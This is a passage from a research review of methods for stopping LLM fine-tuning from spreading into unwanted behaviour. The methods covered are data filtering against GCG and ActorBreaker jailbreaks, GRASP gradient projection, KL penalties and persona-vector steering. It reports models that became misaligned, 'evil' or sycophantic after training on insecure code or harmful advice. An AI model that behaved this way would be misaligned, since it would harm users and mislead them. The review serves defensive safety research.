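SafeTulu gave the lowest attack success rate in every model. The largest fall, in Qwen, was 10.7 percentage points, or 22% of the original rate. In Llama 3.1 8B, random removal also lowered the rate, so only part of the improvement there is due to the choice of examples. On ActorBreaker, an attack that approaches a harmful request over several turns of conversation, success rates were 3.0 to 6.7 points lower than after training on all of Tulu 3.

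The models mostly kept their abilities in mathematics, coding, medicine and instruction following. They also did not consistently refuse more harmless requests, so the extra safety did not come simply from refusing more often. Some apparent gains in ability are uncertain. For example, Qwen's score on school mathematics rose from 52.6% to 58.1%, but the first figure has a standard error of 8.2 points.

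#### How strong the comparison with a judge is

The judge, Qwen 3 8B, scored each example's safety from 0 to 5, and Reddy and colleagues broke ties at the cut-off randomly. The judge filter removed between 15.4% and 15.6% of several very different mathematics and coding subsets, which suggests that most of those examples had the same score and that the filter chose among them by random tie-breaking. If it removed about 15.5% of all harmless-looking data this way, the judge gave a worse score to only about 5% of the dataset, and the rest of the 20% removed was chosen at random.

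Smaller filters are therefore a fairer test of the judge. In Llama 3.2 1B, the researchers tried several sizes:

| Share removed | Judge filter, GCG success | Gradient filter, GCG success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

At 5% and 10%, the difference between the filters was too small to distinguish from noise. The gradient filter had a clear advantage at 20%, perhaps because gradients can rank examples that a judge rates equally harmless. Its benefit disappeared at 40%, so a developer can't assume that a stricter filter is safer.

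Reddy and colleagues also looked for patterns in the removed data. In one mathematics subset, records of failed Python runs were 1.71 times as common among removed examples as among kept ones. In another subset, requests for a simple Python function were more common among removed examples, and calculus was less common. The researchers call these patterns suggestive because they did not remove each type of example separately and retrain.

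An unmodified 0.6-billion-parameter model could improve the filtering of Tulu 3, even though unmodified 24- and 32-billion-parameter models could barely recognise insecure code. The connection between the data and the behaviour is more direct in the filtering case, because the unsafe answers used for filtering resemble what the jailbreak tests measure, whereas insecure code and praise for dictators have little in common on the surface.

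### Removing a direction from the gradient

Instead of removing examples, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, remove part of the gradient. Their method, GRASP, has three steps:

1. Finetune the model normally with LoRA.
2. For each weight matrix, find the unit vectors **u** and **v** for which **uv**ᵀ accounts for the largest part of the weight change. These are its top singular vectors.
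3. Discard the finetuned weights and train again from the original model, replacing each gradient G with G − (**u**ᵀG**v**)**uv**ᵀ.

For example, if **u** = **v** = (1, 0) and G has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), the new gradient has rows (0, 1) and (0, 1). Training then leaves the top-left entry of the weight matrix at its existing value.

The method assumes that a shared persona, such as a malicious programmer, adds a component in the same direction to every example's gradient, while the task gradients spread over many directions. It also assumes that the persona component is much larger than the average task gradient. Under these assumptions, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the largest direction in the weight change lies close to the persona's direction. If the persona component is ten times as long as the average task gradient, and that gradient spreads evenly over 25 directions, the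 match falls short of perfect by at most 0.04, plus a sampling error that shrinks with more data.

GRASP was tested on a 32-billion-parameter coding model finetuned on insecure code and compared with concept ablation finetuning, an earlier approach that removes labelled directions from the activations during training. Another test used GRASP's gradient projection with a direction built from labelled aligned and misaligned answers. The table excludes incoherent answers.

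| Method | Misaligned answers | Insecure code on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal finetuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, two versions | 0.5% and 2.4% | 84.8% and 87.3% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, one epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, two epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, two epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

After three epochs (passes over the data), GRASP had removed all measured misalignment while keeping 98% of the target performance. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model finetuned on bad medical advice, it reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5% (from about 22 to 4 in a test of 800) without changing how well the model learned the medical style. In a third experiment, on right-leaning financial posts from Reddit, it more than halved the model's political drift on other subjects.

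Adam's rescaling could push the weights back along the blocked direction, so the researchers checked for this in the medical model. The average cosine between the weight change and **uv**ᵀ fell from 0.72 to 0.015, so little of the blocked change returned.

However, the tables include no control that blocks an unrelated direction. A random direction would be too weak a control, because it would contain almost none of the gradient. In the medical model, the direction that GRASP blocked accounted for about 60% of the squared length of the original weight change, so a fair control would have to block an equally large share. Early stopping would be another useful comparison, since Schreiber and Goldstein's models had learned most of the insecure-code task before they became misaligned.

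#### Evidence that the choice of direction matters

Nadaf tried a similar projection with a persona subspace extracted from prompts before finetuning. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Applying the persona projection to the weight gradients instead left the misalignment rate at about 27%. Removing the persona subspace from the activations also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data.

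GRASP takes its directions from the weight change that finetuning makes, which may explain why it worked when Nadaf's gradient projection did not. GRASP therefore needs a complete finetuning run before the one it protects. The experiments used different models and data, so they don't show whether the source of the directions caused the difference in results.

Blocking a direction may also fail to suppress the behaviour permanently. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that discourages finetuning from strengthening a fixed set of internal features. The method reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six kinds of data, but misalignment returned with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers. Curvature can also cause the behaviour to return by turning later gradients towards directions that the projection does not cover.

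### A simple penalty did better

In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour to limit spillover. They finetuned Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice while trying to keep its other answers aligned.

The gradient projection method removed the part of each gradient from the medical data that lay along gradients from the well-behaved examples. Another method, O-LoRA, kept the LoRA updates for the two kinds of data in perpendicular subspaces. But a simple KL penalty gave a better trade-off between learning the medical behaviour and staying aligned elsewhere. The penalty grew with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the finetuned model's probabilities on the well-behaved examples had moved from the original model's.

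A possible reason is that the penalty measures changes in the outputs. Suppose two well-behaved examples have loss gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their average is (1, 0), so a projection based on the average leaves a medical gradient of (0, 1) unchanged. A step along that gradient lowers the loss on the first example and raises it on the second. The average loss stays the same to first order, but the KL penalty rises because both outputs have changed.

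Azarbal and colleagues also trained Gemma 2B to find greatest common divisors, using data in which users proposed only correct answers and the assistant always agreed. The model became more likely to agree with wrong answers, including about medicine and capital cities. The results varied widely between runs, so this experiment is weaker evidence about which method works best. Mixing examples of good behavior into the training data was not enough alone in either experiment.

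The benchmark's projection used different directions from GRASP's, so the results don't show that GRASP is worse than a KL penalty. But the GRASP experiments did not include a KL penalty for comparison. Until researchers compare the two on the same model and data, a developer with some well-behaved examples has good reason to try the penalty first.

### Freezing the parts that two tasks share

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026; a different group from the two Li and colleagues discussed earlier) tested whether spillover between skills passes through shared parts of a model in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They estimated how much each connection between components mattered to a task by multiplying the gradient of the task's score by the change in activation when they hid the relevant words in the input. They kept the 400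 most important connections for each task.

For pairs of dissimilar tasks, such as sentiment classification and translation, greater overlap between these connections correlated with a larger drop in performance on the second task after finetuning on the first. The researchers then froze the shared components and finetuned the rest. In all nine reported cases, performance on the second task was better than after ordinary finetuning, by 2% to 84% of its previous value.

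This fits the idea that the damage comes from changes to shared components, but freezing any large part of a model can protect old skills by limiting how much the model learns. Li and colleagues don't report a control that freezes random components or the partly frozen model's performance on the new task, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from choosing the shared components.

### Changing the gradient with a persona vector

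*Shifting the Gradient*, by Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, provides the most direct test of a trait direction. It studies *preventative steering*, which adds a persona vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during finetuning and removes it afterwards.

Researchers can add a vector along the evil direction during training to keep a model from becoming evil. Suppose the loss on evil answers is ½(*a* − 1)², where *a* is the activation along that direction. The original model has *a* = 0, so the gradient is −1 and training raises *a*. If the vector adds 1.5, the gradient becomes 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and training lowers *a* instead. After the researchers remove the vector, the model is less evil than it was at the start.

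Grant and colleagues observed this reversal when they added the evil vector to Qwen2.5-7B on evil training data. Adding a random vector produced a similar gradient opposing that vector but left the gradient along the evil direction almost unchanged.

They then changed the gradients directly, without adding any vector. At each layer and token, they forced the component of the activation gradient along a chosen direction to reduce the activation, forced it to increase the activation, or removed it. The table gives the average evil score, from 0 to 100, after one epoch on evil data.

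| Direction altered | No change | Forced to reduce | Forced to increase | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil vector | 76.4 | 9.1 | 93.8 | 78.2 |
| Random vector | 76.4 | 80.0 | 70.7 | 74.6 |

The evil direction has a causal effect on the trait, since forcing the gradient either way along it changed the trait far more than doing the same with a random direction. Forcing an increase produced a score of 60 even when the training data was harmless. But these changes damaged the model, and its answers became incoherent with longer training.

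Removing the gradient along the evil direction did not protect the model at all. One reason is that training changes activations only through the weights, so a gradient along one direction can also move activations along another. If the gradient is (0, 1) but the weights turn this into an activation change along (−0.5, −1), the activation moves along the first direction even though the gradient there is zero. A correction along a direction can therefore work well even if the model can also learn the trait in other ways.

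#### A successful forecast across traits

The researchers also used gradients to predict whether a vector for one trait would protect against another. Before finetuning, adding the evil vector made the gradient point against both evil and sycophancy, while adding the sycophancy vector made it point against only sycophancy.

The training results matched the forecast. After training on evil data, the evil score was 90.8 without protection, 42.6 with the evil vector and 81.2 with the sycophancy vector. On sycophantic data, either vector provided some protection. This is a rare case in which a gradient cosine measured before training correctly predicted an asymmetric effect, although the test covered only two traits. The forecast could be asymmetric because the researchers measured how adding each vector changed the gradient, instead of taking one cosine between the two traits.

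### Why interventions can work when pairwise forecasts fail

A filter can benefit from a score that barely predicts the effect of any single example. Suppose the score's correlation with each example's true effect on safety is 0.1, which explains 1% of the variation. If both are normally distributed, the fifth of examples with the highest scores have true effects that average 0.14 standard deviations above the mean. Over the 188,000 examples removed from Tulu 3, random variation in that average would be about 0.002 standard deviations. The small average difference adds up across the removed examples, whereas a forecast for one cell of the spillover matrix involves no such averaging.

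A filter also only needs to rank examples. If every gradient in a dataset has a similar positive dot product with unsafe behaviour, this shared drift may make the total a poor predictor of how unsafe the model will become, but the differences between examples can still show which to remove first.

Interventions on gradients have the different advantage of being able to act at every training step. Grant and colleagues corrected each new gradient, so they did not need the first gradient to stay valid.

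A successful intervention with good controls shows that a signal identifies examples or directions that affect spillover in that setting, but not that it can predict how large the spillover will be or which other traits will change. Reddy and colleagues, for instance, tested general safety but not specific behaviours such as sycophancy, so a developer using their filter would still have to measure those separately.
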